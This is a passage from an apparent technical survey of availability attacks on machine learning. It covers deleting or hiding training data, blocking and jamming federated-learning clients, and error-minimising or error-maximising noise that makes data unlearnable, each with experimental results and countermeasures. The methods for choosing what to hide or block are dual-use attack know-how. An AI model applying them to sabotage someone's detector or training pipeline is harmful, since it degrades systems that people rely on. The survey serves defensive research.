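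On MNIST, an attacker who knew the model succeeded every time against a small neural network, and one who didn't know it succeeded in 45% of trials with two digits. Against a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, an attacker who knew the model succeeded 80% of the time. Deep image classifiers were much harder to attack. An attacker who didn't know the model succeeded in 14%, 15% and 25% of trials against three that were trained on 2,500 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

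Barash and colleagues describe the change in overall accuracy as negligible in all these experiments, though they give no figures. Their theoretical argument suggests why it should be small. In a small region around the chosen input, some examples may have that input's correct label and others the label the attacker wants. If the attacker deletes all the examples there with the correct label, a learner that fits the remaining data well will tend to give the whole region the other label. Nothing changes outside the region, so the additional error is at most the share of all inputs that fall inside it and have the label the attacker removed.

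Barash and colleagues' method preserves a detector's overall accuracy, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants the whole detector switched off. It might still work for a narrower availability attack, in which someone deletes the legitimate messages most similar to a particular message from the training data so that a spam filter blocks that message. Barash and colleagues did not test the method on a spam filter or an intrusion detector.

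Deletion is also less effective than mislabelling. *Datamodels* (2022) found that image classifiers' predictions on CIFAR-10 were less sensitive to removing training images than to mislabelling them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to change the prediction. Removal can change an answer only if the model depends on a small set of examples to get it right. Mislabelled examples give the model evidence for the wrong answer, so they can work even when many correct examples remain. An attacker would therefore have most reason to delete data when altering it is impossible or too easy to detect.

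### Hiding individual values

*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls cryptographically signed sensor records before they reach the analyst. The attacker can't change or invent a value without a valid signature, but can still withhold some values, because the signatures don't prove that the dataset is complete. The researchers call this adversarial missingness.

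The attack exploits the assumptions analysts usually make about missing data. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Values are "missing completely at random" if their absence is unrelated to the data, as when a faulty disk loses records at random. They are "missing at random" if their absence depends only on values the analyst can still see. They are "missing not at random" if their absence can also depend on the hidden values themselves, as when an attacker hides high readings because they are high. Most methods with proven guarantees assume one of the first two cases, and in general the analyst can't tell from the data alone whether the assumption holds.

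The 2023 attacks target causal structure learning, in which an algorithm uses data to infer which variables affect which others. The attacker wants to remove a real causal link from the result. To keep the result plausible, the attacker finds the model closest to the true one that lacks the link, then hides values so that the remaining data seem to come from that false model. The attacker can keep each record with a probability proportional to how much more likely it is under the false model than under the true one, or train a neural network to decide which values to hide, with an optional penalty for hiding too many.

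In a simulation with three variables and 1,000 records, the neural network hid 27% of the data. The link disappeared in all 50 trials for every algorithm that Koyuncu and colleagues tested, while hiding the same amount at random never removed it. The difference between the attack and random loss was less clear in the other experiments. In a simulation with six variables, the first method hid 70% of the values of two variables, so much that random loss sometimes removed the link too. On a real biological dataset with 853 records, the attack hid 13.9% of all values and succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the algorithm, compared with 15% to 100% for random loss of the same size.

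Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, applied the idea to linear and logistic regression. These models give each feature a coefficient that describes its effect on the outcome, and the attacker wants the analyst to conclude that an important feature has no effect. The researchers express this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

minimise over φ: Δ(θ̃(φ), θ_α) + λ *m*(φ), where θ̃(φ) = argmax_θ *f̃*(θ, φ).

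Here φ stands for the parameters of a neural network that gives the probability of hiding each value. The inner problem, on the right, predicts the coefficients θ̃ that the analyst will get from the incomplete data. The attacker wants these to be close to θ_α, the coefficients of the best-fitting model that ignores the important feature, and Δ measures how far apart they are. The term *m*(φ) is the expected share of missing values, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping it low. The attacker solves the inner problem, adjusts φ to bring the predicted coefficients closer to the target, and repeats.

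Working with probabilities makes this manageable. A dataset with *N* records and *d* values in each has 2^(*Nd*) possible patterns of missing values, far too many to search. Probabilities can change smoothly, so the attacker can improve them a little at a time by gradient descent. For an analyst who discards every incomplete record, which is called complete-case analysis, the inner objective is

*f̃*(θ, φ) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*_φ(*zᵢ*) *J*(*zᵢ*; θ),

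where *p*_φ(*zᵢ*) is the probability that record *zᵢ* stays complete and *J* measures how well the coefficients fit it. Each record's influence on the result is therefore proportional to its chance of staying complete. The researchers derive similar objectives for analysts who fill each gap with the feature's average (mean imputation) or with a prediction from the other features (regression imputation).

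The attacks were tested on four public datasets. In each dataset, the attacks hid values of only one feature, chosen from those with a highly significant effect. The table shows the percentage of that feature's values that each attack hid.

| Dataset and feature | Attack on mean imputation | Attack on complete-case analysis | Attack on regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, median income | 18.1% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
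| Wine quality, alcohol | 5.5% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| German credit, instalment rate | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Diabetes, sex | not applicable | 12.5% | not applicable |

Whenever the attacker correctly guessed how the analyst would handle missing values, the feature's effect was no longer statistically significant on average over 20 trials. Removing the same number of values at random did not eliminate significance in any of these cases. All but two of the attacks needed to withhold less than 20% of the feature's values. Both exceptions were on the California housing data, where income is a very strong predictor of house prices.

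The attacks were less reliable when the attacker guessed the analyst's method for handling missing data wrongly. For example, attacks designed for mean imputation failed against complete-case analysis on the housing and wine data. The most robust method was MICE, which fills the gaps in each feature using the others and repeats this several times, but it failed to protect the German credit and diabetes results. All the attacks also assume that the attacker can see the analyst's full dataset and knows the type of model the analyst will fit.

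Whether anyone would notice the attack depends on how much the feature matters for prediction. On the wine data, accuracy stayed at about 72%, but on the housing data, the successful matched attacks raised the normalised prediction error from 0.42 to between 0.58 and 0.59. An analyst with a complete test set could detect that increase.

Koyuncu and colleagues also tried a defence called data valuation, which scores each training example by its usefulness on a clean validation set and discards the least useful ones. Discarding 30% of the examples restored the significance of income on the housing data, but the defence failed on the wine data even after discarding 50%. Discarding so much data adds to the loss the defence is meant to repair. Filters for suspicious training data can cause the same problem even without an attack.

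The omission and missingness attacks are all designed to produce a chosen conclusion while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. They show that carefully choosing what to remove can achieve far more than random loss of the same size, but not whether an attacker could make a detector fail in general, or how much data they would have to remove to do so. The bilevel method could in principle be used to produce a model that raises alarms on as much normal activity as possible, but neither of the two missingness papers tests this.

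### Anomaly detectors and the lack of direct tests

Few published experiments, if any, seem to test an attacker who deletes chosen examples from an anomaly detector's training data. Deletion has received little attention even for ordinary classifiers. Barash and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their earlier paper possibly described the only published attack to rely on omission alone.

Recent experiments on anomaly detectors still concentrate on data that the attacker adds or alters. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests attackers who either insert attack data into training data that should be normal or perturb some of the normal observations. It keeps the validation and test data clean, but acknowledges that this may be optimistic because a compromise of the historian, the database that stores a plant's past sensor readings, could affect more than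 the training data. An attacker with access to the historian could also delete a behaviour from both the training data and the data used to set the threshold, so the operator would have no sign of the problem until the behaviour occurred again.

To test the attack directly, an evaluator would delete the training examples of a chosen behaviour, retrain the detector, and compare it with one retrained after the same amount of data was deleted at random. The evaluator would need to report false alarms separately for the affected people or machines, since ten deletions can make one backup job unusable without changing the overall rate much. The test should also cover the wider attack, which removes many behaviours or the highest-scoring events, because it is the one that could overwhelm the analysts.

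Barash and colleagues note that a defender who knows how large the dataset should be may detect an omission. Ten missing records out of 10,000 are easy to overlook in a rough count, but every gap would be visible if the sensor numbered its records before signing them. The defender still would not know what the missing records contained, and numbering would not help if the attacker had stopped the sensor from recording the events. Gaps are also less suspicious where they are routine. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model by sending updates, and some updates never arrive.

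## Cutting off data in distributed and regularly retrained systems

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one model without handing over their data. A group of hospitals could build a shared intrusion detector this way while each kept its own network logs. The results of training still have to cross a network repeatedly, and an attacker who interrupts that traffic can stop part of the data from influencing the model. A detector trained in one place has a similar weakness if it depends on a steady supply of new records and labels.

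### How updates reach the shared model

In federated averaging, a widely used method, a server picks *m* of its *n* clients for each round of training and sends them the current model. Each client *i* trains the model on its own data and returns an update *Uᵢ*, the change it would make to the model's parameters. The server adds the average of these changes to the old model:

*f*ₜ = *f*ₜ₋₁ + η (1/*m*) Σ *Uᵢ*,

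where η controls the size of the step. It then starts the next round with the new model.

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, study an attacker positioned between the clients and the server. The attacker might jam a client's wireless link, take over a router or divert internet routes. Jamming requires being near the client, so it is hard to jam clients in many places. A router is harder to compromise but may carry the traffic of many clients. Encryption stops the attacker from reading or forging updates, but not from blocking them. The server averages the updates it receives, so a blocked client's data have no influence in that round.

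### Finding the clients worth blocking

Severi and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the model to fail on one class of input and work normally on the rest. Often only a few clients hold many examples of that class, and the attacker has to work out which ones.

To do this, the attacker collects some examples of the class, *D**, and joins the training as an ordinary client to receive the shared model in each round. The attacker then measures how much client *j* reduced the model's loss ℓ on those examples in round *t*:

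*L*ₜʲ = ℓ(*f*ₜ₋₁, *D**) − ℓ(*f*ₜʲ, *D**).

Without encryption, *f*ₜʲ is the client's own model, which the attacker can read in transit. With encryption, the attacker can see only which clients took part, so the attacker uses the new shared model as *f*ₜʲ and credits every participant with the whole round's improvement. After enough rounds, the attacker averages each client's scores and blocks the clients with the highest averages.

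Encryption makes identifying the clients that hold the target class slower and less accurate. Suppose 15 of 60 clients hold the class and ten take part in each round. The chance that a round includes none of the 15 is about 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so the attacker nearly always credits clients that hold the class together with clients that don't. By round 30 on a text dataset, the attacker had identified all 15 without encryption and an average of ten with it.

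The researchers used three public datasets: EMNIST (handwritten digits, divided among 100 clients), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing, 60 clients) and DBPedia-14 (articles in 14 categories, 60 clients). The table shows the final accuracy on the target class when 15 clients held examples of it and the attacker blocked five clients. Each figure is an average of four runs.

| Dataset | No attack | Five random clients | Five chosen clients, encrypted | Five chosen clients, unencrypted |
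|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| DBPedia-14 | 53% | 54% | 6% | 1% |

Blocking random clients made almost no difference. Blocking clients the attacker chose ruined the text classifier's accuracy on the target class but had little effect on the digit classifier, where the attacker also found it harder to identify which clients to block.

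In a longer experiment with a different DBPedia category, blocking five clients reduced accuracy on that category from 87% to 17% without encryption and to 22% with it. Accuracy over all 14 categories fell only from 96% to 91% in the unencrypted case. The 70-point loss in one of 14 equally common categories accounts for that five-point drop, so the other categories were hardly affected. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

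The attack also works when the attacker can observe only some of the clients. On FashionMNIST, with encryption, an attacker who could observe 20 of the 60 clients reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

None of these models was an intrusion detector or a spam filter. In a shared detector, the attack would cause misses if the target class were a type of intrusion. If the target class were instead one hospital's legitimate activity, the detector could start to flag that activity because it had not learned it, which would be a targeted availability attack.

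### Choosing the remaining clients more often

Severi and colleagues' defence uses the attacker's own method. The server scores the clients on its own examples of the class it wants to protect, then selects the most helpful ones with higher probability. If it doubles the selection probability of 15 clients out of 60, the probability for the other 45 falls by a third, so each of the 15 becomes three times as likely to take part as any of the others. The helpful clients that the attacker has not blocked can then make up for the blocked ones.

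The researchers also combined blocking with poisoning. A few malicious clients trained on mislabelled examples of the target class and multiplied their updates by ten to outweigh honest clients. The server usually counters this by clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size. The table gives accuracy on the DBPedia category from the longer experiment.

| Attack and defence | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
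|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% |
| Blocking, no defence | 17% | 22% |
| Blocking, changed selection | 96% | 97% |
| Blocking and poisoning, no defence | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning, clipping only | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning, changed selection only | 3% | 5% |
| Blocking and poisoning, both defences | 94% | 95% |

Changing the selection raised accuracy above the original 87% because the category had been under-represented even before the attack. Neither defence helped on its own against the combined attack, because clipping doesn't restore missing updates and changing the selection doesn't limit the malicious ones.

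Recovery was less complete when few clients held the class. When nine clients in the EMNIST test held the digit 1 and the attacker blocked six of them, accuracy on that digit fell from 92% to 25%, and the defence brought it back to 76%. If the attacker blocks every client with the relevant data, changing which clients are selected can't help, and the server has to recruit new ones. The server also needs examples of the class in advance. This is a serious limitation for a detector, because its owners may not know which behaviour an attacker will choose.

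Privacy protection can also weaken the defence. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so it has no better information than an attacker facing encrypted traffic. In the experiments, changed selection still restored the DBPedia category to 96%. But against the combined attack on the digit 1, the two defences reached only 84%, compared with 94% when the server could see individual updates and the attacker could not.

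### Random dropout and chosen dropout

Federated systems are designed to tolerate some clients dropping out. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that trained models on Android phones, with about 10 million active devices a day. On average, between 6% and 10% of participating phones dropped out because of computing errors, lost connections or changes in eligibility, such as being unplugged. The server typically selected 130% of the number of phones it needed, ignored late ones and abandoned the training round if too few reported.

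Later experiments mostly support this tolerance. *LightSecAgg* (2021) tests secure aggregation with 10%, 30% and 50% of users dropping out at random. In *FedFog* (2025), unpredictable dropout of 20% of clients reduced accuracy by 6.7 points to 81.3%, while the same share of clients with flipped labels reduced it to 77.5%. *Keep It Simple* (2023) also found federated learning robust to random dropout, but when a site was lost completely, the effect depended on which site it was.

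Spare clients protect against random loss because the remaining clients probably hold similar data, but they don't protect a class whose data only a few clients hold. In Severi and colleagues' experiments with 60 clients, an attacker who blocked five of them removed an average of 8.3% of the updates in each round. That is within the ordinary dropout range at Google, so a server that checked only the number of missing updates would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

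Even ordinary dropout isn't completely random. Google's phones trained only while charging and on an unmetered connection, which many people in some countries rarely have. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the model and relied on live tests of the finished model to reveal any harm. They had not seen a problem, though they expected this to vary between applications.

*Combating Client Dropout in Federated Learning via Friend Model Substitution* (2022) proposes replacing a missing client's model with that of another client, called a friend. This should work best when the friend has similar data and is still connected. An attacker who blocks every client with a certain kind of data also blocks the useful friends.

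### Jamming the training traffic

Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, simulated ten radio sensors that learned to tell two kinds of signal apart. Without an attack, the shared model was 94.4% accurate. Jamming the uplink, which carries updates to the server, reduced accuracy to as low as 84.8% when the attacker blocked one sensor. Jamming the downlink, which carries the shared model back, reduced accuracy to 63.1%.

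The downlink attack did more damage because the jammed sensor kept training its own old model and sending the results to the server, which averaged them with the rest. The attacker forged none of these updates, but they prevented the shared model from converging.

The attack's effect depended heavily on which sensor was jammed. The best uplink target was the sensor with the least accurate local model, probably because its data were unlike the others', while the best downlink target was the sensor with the most accurate model. When the attacker jammed a random sensor's downlink, the shared model reached 95.1%, slightly better than without an attack. The attacker chose targets by overhearing the sensors' models for three rounds, which encryption would prevent. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that an attacker might also infer accuracy from how the sensors behave.

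*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) later tested jamming on a learned detector. It simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data, learning to recognise malicious floods of safety messages. Each vehicle exchanged models with its neighbours, without a central server. The attacker cut the incoming links of the vehicles that were most accurate when all the vehicles shared models.

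| Vehicles jammed | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the worst vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 80% | 69% |
| 50 | 74% | 56% |
| All | 68% | 47% |

Average accuracy fell gradually because a jammed vehicle could still learn from its own messages. The vehicles with the least useful data of their own lost the most accuracy. Demir and colleagues report only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses.

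Jamming and poisoning together sometimes did much more harm than poisoning alone. With every label flipped on 47 vehicles, average accuracy was 66%, and jamming another set of 25 vehicles reduced it to 48%. But with 70 vehicles poisoned, jamming 47 raised accuracy from 53% to 56%, because it cut some of the misleading models off from the network.

An attacker can also delay training without making the final model worse. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) built a test 5G network with three clients. They showed that an eavesdropper could usually infer from unencrypted scheduling messages which type of model a client was training. They then jammed selected clients. When the server waited for every client, the average round with one type of model took 243 seconds under jamming instead of 44, and total training time rose by 152%. Final accuracy was practically unchanged, at 89.4% with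 jamming and 89.2% without.

For a detector, a delay like this postpones protection against new intrusions. The delay depends on the server waiting for every client, which allows one client to hold up training. Google's server didn't wait for late phones, so jamming would have removed their updates from the round instead of stalling it. An attacker could use such a cutoff to exclude chosen data.

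*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends asynchronous training, in which the server uses each update as it arrives. It also recommends fallback channels and coded computation, which makes partial results usable when some updates are lost. Shuvo and colleagues' results suggest that asynchronous training has its own drawback. Jamming no longer stalled training, but prolonged jamming greatly increased one model's error. In another test, the error kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped, before returning almost to normal.

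### A central detector that can't keep up

A detector trained in one place has no client updates to block, but its owners still need recent data to retrain it as the network changes. An attacker can interfere with the records or labels, or delay the labels.

If all telemetry (the records that sensors and computers send to a central store) stops, the operator will probably notice, and the old model stays in use. But retraining may finish normally if only one office's telemetry is missing. If the detector trains on the latest 30 days of records, each day of blocked telemetry removes one thirtieth of that office's usual examples, and after 30 days none are left. The new model may then flag the office's work more often than the old one.

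A supervised detector can also fall behind even when its telemetry is complete. If labels arrive *L* days after an event and the owners retrain every *R* days, the newest labelled event in the current model's training data is between *L* and *L* + *R* days old. With weekly retraining and a three-day delay, that event is three to ten days old. An attacker who keeps the analysts so busy that their verdicts take 30 days raises its age to 30 to 37 days, even though the owners still retrain every week.

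The damage depends on how quickly the network changes. Suppose new harmless activity replaces 0.5% of traffic each month and the detector flags all of it. A false-positive rate that starts at 0.5% will reach about 3.5% after six months without retraining, or 350 false alarms per 10,000 harmless events instead of 50.

Real detectors can become unreliable much sooner. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, three of the five detectors became unreliable in the week after one day of training. That training was very short, so the detectors' age alone may not explain their false alarms.

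Those tests measured how detectors decay without fresh data. Nobody blocked the data, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could do so. They do suggest what might happen if an attacker succeeded, because a detector cut off from all new data should decay in the same way as one that its owners never retrain. To measure the effect of an attack, an evaluator would compare the cut-off detector with an identical one retrained on schedule.

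### Noticing that data are missing

The most direct protection is a second route for the data, such as a separate connection that carries copies. A sensor can also keep its records until the central store confirms receipt, but this works only if it keeps them for longer than the blockage lasts. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps delete old training data after a set period, which saves space on the phone, but examples are lost if a blockage outlasts that period. Two sensors that share a router provide little extra protection against somebody who controls it.

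Operators can also watch how much data arrives. In Google's system, phones logged each stage of training, and automatic monitors raised an alert when the totals changed substantially. Operators could use the logs to distinguish a phone that failed just after loading the model from one that finished training but couldn't upload the result, which points to a network problem. Bonawitz and colleagues found through this monitoring that phones dropped out of some training much more often than expected. The number of participating phones in a mainly American population varied fourfold over a day, so a useful monitor has to compare each hour with the same hour on other days.

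The total number of updates can hide a targeted attack. When an attacker blocks five of 60 clients, the total falls by about 8%, but if all five belong to a group of 15, that group's updates fall by a third. Counting by site, type of device or kind of activity makes the loss easier to see, but the operator must know which clients belong together. That can conflict with privacy in systems where clients take part anonymously, as Google's phones did.

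Small groups remain difficult to monitor. If a group normally produces 200 independent events a day, random variation has a standard deviation of about 14. An alarm set three standard deviations below normal goes off at 157 events or fewer, so an attacker can remove about a fifth of the group's data without triggering it. For a backup job with ten events a day, the same rule triggers an alarm only when every event is missing. Real events tend to come in bursts, which makes the limits even looser.

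With 1,000 groups of 200 events and this limit, the monitor will also raise roughly one false alarm a day by chance alone. Operators can reduce the number by alerting only when a shortage lasts several days, but an attacker then has those days to work in. Once the monitor detects a real gap, operators can try to recover the records or keep using the old model until they arrive.

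## Data that is present but cannot be learned from

An operator who counts incoming records can notice when some are missing, but not when a model can't learn anything useful from the ones that arrive. Researchers have created such data mainly with images, by altering training pictures in ways people can hardly see. A model trained on the altered pictures does well on them and badly on ordinary ones.

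*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave these pictures their usual name. Many papers call the method an "availability attack", though Barreno and colleagues were concerned with whether a detector remains usable. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method makes the data unavailable to machine learning. The two meanings overlap when a model learns too little to be usable.

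### Error-minimising noise

Suppose the owner of a picture *x* with the label *y*, such as "bird", wants to make it useless for training. The owner adds noise δ, a small change to each pixel, chosen by solving

min over θ: E[ min over δ: ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here *f*_θ is the owner's own model with parameters θ, ℓ is its loss, and ε limits the size of the change. In most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. The owner alternates between the two minimisations:

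1. Train the model for a few steps on the altered pictures.
2. Adjust the pixels of each picture 20 times, each time in the direction that lowers the loss, and trim any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat until the model gets fewer than 1% of the altered pictures wrong.

A model learns by correcting its errors. With this noise, even a barely trained model can find the right label, so the loss soon falls close to zero and there is little left to correct. The model never has to learn what a bird looks like. Clean pictures don't contain the noise, so the model has almost no basis for labelling them.

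To find out what the model learns instead, Yu and colleagues separated the noise from the pictures and trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to predict each picture's label from its noise alone. It fitted the noise perfectly, but the same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of the clean pictures. The noise therefore works as a shortcut, a pattern that is easier to learn than the picture's content and predicts the label just as well during training. This result contradicts Huang and colleagues' view that noise designed separately for each picture has no explicit correlation with the label.

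To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues generated random patterns that were similar within each class and different between classes, without optimising anything. These worked about as well as the designed noise and took less than three seconds to make instead of about an hour. However, a shortcut has to survive the trainer's normal processing, so the patterns had to consist of small blocks of pixels. When every pixel varied separately, routine cropping and flipping of the training pictures was enough to keep the model accurate.

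### Error-maximising noise

The opposite approach uses noise that raises the loss of a model already trained on clean pictures:

max over δ: Σ ℓ(*f*_θ*(*xᵢ* + δᵢ), *yᵢ*), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) adds to training data the kind of noise that attackers normally use for evasion. The noise is designed to fool a trained model whose parameters θ* stay fixed. If it makes that model classify a picture of a dog as a cat, the picture keeps its correct label, "dog". A new model trained on such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs.

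This model learns many things that are wrong. When Fowl and colleagues replaced each label with the one the first model had assigned to the altered picture, accuracy on clean pictures rose from about 6% to 76%. A trainer can't use this relabelling as a defence without the first model, which requires the original data.

Huang and colleagues had found that error-maximising noise didn't stop a model from learning when each picture had its own noise. They adjusted the pixels 20 times, while Fowl and colleagues adjusted them 250 times. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the different results to the number of adjustments, although Fowl and colleagues also designed their noise to allow for data augmentation (random changes to pictures during training).

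The table shows the original results, all from 2021 and all for ResNet-18, a small image classifier. In each case, the researchers altered every training image and tested the model on clean ones.

| Training pictures | Type of noise | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | Error-minimising | 96% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Error-minimising | 95% | 20% |
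| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Error-minimising | 71% | 15% |
| Part of ImageNet, 100 classes | Error-minimising | 60% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Error-maximising | 95% | 6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Error-maximising | 67% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random class patterns | 95% | 14% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so error-maximising noise made the model worse than useless.

### The effect of some clean data

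These results depend on altering nearly all of the training data. Huang and colleagues also altered only some of the CIFAR-10 images and compared a model trained on all the images with one trained only on the unaltered ones.

| Share of pictures altered | Accuracy, trained on all pictures | Accuracy, trained on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
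| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

The model learned little from the altered pictures, but they didn't stop it from learning from the others. Altering 80% of the data did slightly less harm than deleting the same pictures would have. Even a relatively small number of clean pictures helps a lot. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), a model reached 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only 2,500 pictures were clean and the other 95% carried a strengthened form of error-minimising noise.

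*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) describes an attack meant to do more damage than deleting the data would. The data owner first trains a deliberately bad model on clean pictures mixed with the owner's own pictures, which are given random wrong labels. The owner then restores the correct labels and adds noise to those pictures, designed so that a model trained on them and the clean pictures ends up with parameters close to the bad model's. Yu and Sakuma report that accuracy falls by more than 30% even when part of the data is clean. The owner doesn't need to see the trainer's clean pictures but does need similar ones.

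Altering a small share of the training data can stop a model from learning about one subject if it covers every example of that subject. When Yu and colleagues put error-minimising noise on every picture in one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. In Huang and colleagues' test with faces, 50 people out of 10,575 had altered photographs. The model recognised those 50 in clean photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The effect resembles that of deleting every example of one backup job from a detector's training data, which hardly affects the detector's overall error rate.

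The face model could still determine fairly accurately whether two photographs of those 50 people showed the same person, because it had learned general facial features from the 10,525 others. Huang and colleagues concluded that it is much harder to stop a model from learning general features than to spoil its classification of particular people.

### Countermeasures

The best-studied countermeasure is adversarial training. Before each training step, the trainer changes every picture in the way that most increases the loss, within a limit ρ, and then trains the model on the result:

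min over θ: E[ max over η: ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ + η), *y*) ], where ‖η‖ ≤ ρ.

If ρ is at least the owner's limit ε, one of the changes the trainer considers is η = −δ, which restores the clean picture. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on the clean picture's loss, and reducing it lowers that bound. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of this result.

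The table compares several training methods on CIFAR-10. The column for error-maximising noise uses Fowl and colleagues' variant that pushes all pictures of one class towards the same wrong class.

| Training method | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 7% |
| Cutout (hides part of each picture) | 19% | 8% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another picture) | 22% | 10% |
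| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures) | 59% | 16% |
| Adversarial training | 85% | 83% |

Mixup helped against error-minimising noise only when each picture had its own noise. When all pictures in a class shared the same noise, accuracy with mixup was 18%. Adversarial training did far better than the other methods, but still left accuracy about ten points below ordinary training on clean data. It also needs much more computation and can reduce accuracy far more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a model whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 48% with adversarial training on clean data.

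Owners can design noise to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds the trainer's worst-case change to the owner's optimisation, turning the min-min problem into a min-min-max one. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this and a later method work only if the trainer's perturbation limit is less than half the owner's. The owner can't simply raise their own limit, because the noise would become visible, but a trainer who raises theirs usually loses accuracy.

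JPEG compression takes less computation, and it can remove much of the noise along with the fine detail that people barely notice. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), compressing CIFAR-10 pictures before training raised accuracy by an average of 38% across four kinds of noise, including the paper's own. Compression had little effect on models trained on clean pictures, so a trainer can use it without knowing whether anyone has altered the data.

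A trainer can also look for the noise. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports that simple neural networks could identify every kind of unlearnable example that existed at the time, because a pattern that is easy for a model to learn is also easy to detect. But if the trainer then discards the altered pictures, the owner has still withheld them.

Recent work hasn't settled whether unlearnable data can withstand countermeasures. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5% lower than with the original data, and describes the resulting model as largely unusable. Some of that loss probably comes from adversarial training itself. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* proposes noise that held accuracy to about 46% under adversarial training at one of the limits tested. *A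 Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026), meanwhile, proposes a new countermeasure.

The move to large pretrained models may matter more than either side's latest method. Most early experiments trained a small model from scratch, so it learned only from the altered pictures. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes unlearnable examples as vulnerable to pretraining, and *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models may resist existing methods better because of their size and more extensive training. Researchers are now designing noise for these models too. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), for example, aims to protect pictures and text from unauthorised fine-tuning.

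### Data owners and developers

The papers disagree about who the attacker is. Huang and colleagues call the person who adds the noise the "defender". Yu and Sakuma call the two parties the "data owner" and the "data exploiter", while Fowl and colleagues call them the "poisoner" and the "victim". Tao and colleagues treat the alteration as a malicious attack.

One argument for owners who add noise to their data is that they never consented to its use in training. Yu and colleagues mention a private company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without asking for consent. A person who posts a photograph for friends has no obligation to supply training data, and the photograph is still fit to share with friends after the noise is added. But someone other than the person in the photograph may add the noise. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media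 companies could alter their users' pictures before publishing them, both to protect privacy and to keep a competitive advantage.

Developers have legitimate concerns as well. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out that many organisations can't afford to collect and label all their own data, so they rely on outside sources that an attacker may have compromised. A developer entitled to use a public dataset could end up with a useless model if someone had altered the data, harming the people who depend on it as well. The same noise can protect an owner or sabotage a developer, so whether its use is justified depends on who has rights over the data and what permission the developer had.

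Even where the owner is in the right, the protection may not last. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines two related tools that alter photographs to mislead face recognition: LowKey and Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads. Once somebody has copied an altered photograph, its owner can't change the alterations in that copy, but someone training a face recognition system can wait for a better model. The original version of Fawkes failed against a model released eight months after it. A trainer who doesn't want to wait can run other people's photographs through the public tool and teach a model to treat the altered and original versions alike.

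Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that such tools give people a false sense of security and may encourage them to post photographs they would otherwise keep private. They see legislation as users' only hope. Their argument depends on faces changing slowly, so that old photographs stay useful for years. It would be weaker for a network detector, because traffic drifts and the old data becomes less representative while the detector's owners wait for a better training method.

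### Anomaly detectors and security data

No published study seems to have tested unlearnable examples on an anomaly detector, or on network traffic, malware or other security data. Cinà and colleagues note that most research on poisoning concerns supervised image classifiers, although researchers studied it earlier in cybersecurity. An operator therefore can't use the image results to estimate how much accuracy a detector would lose.

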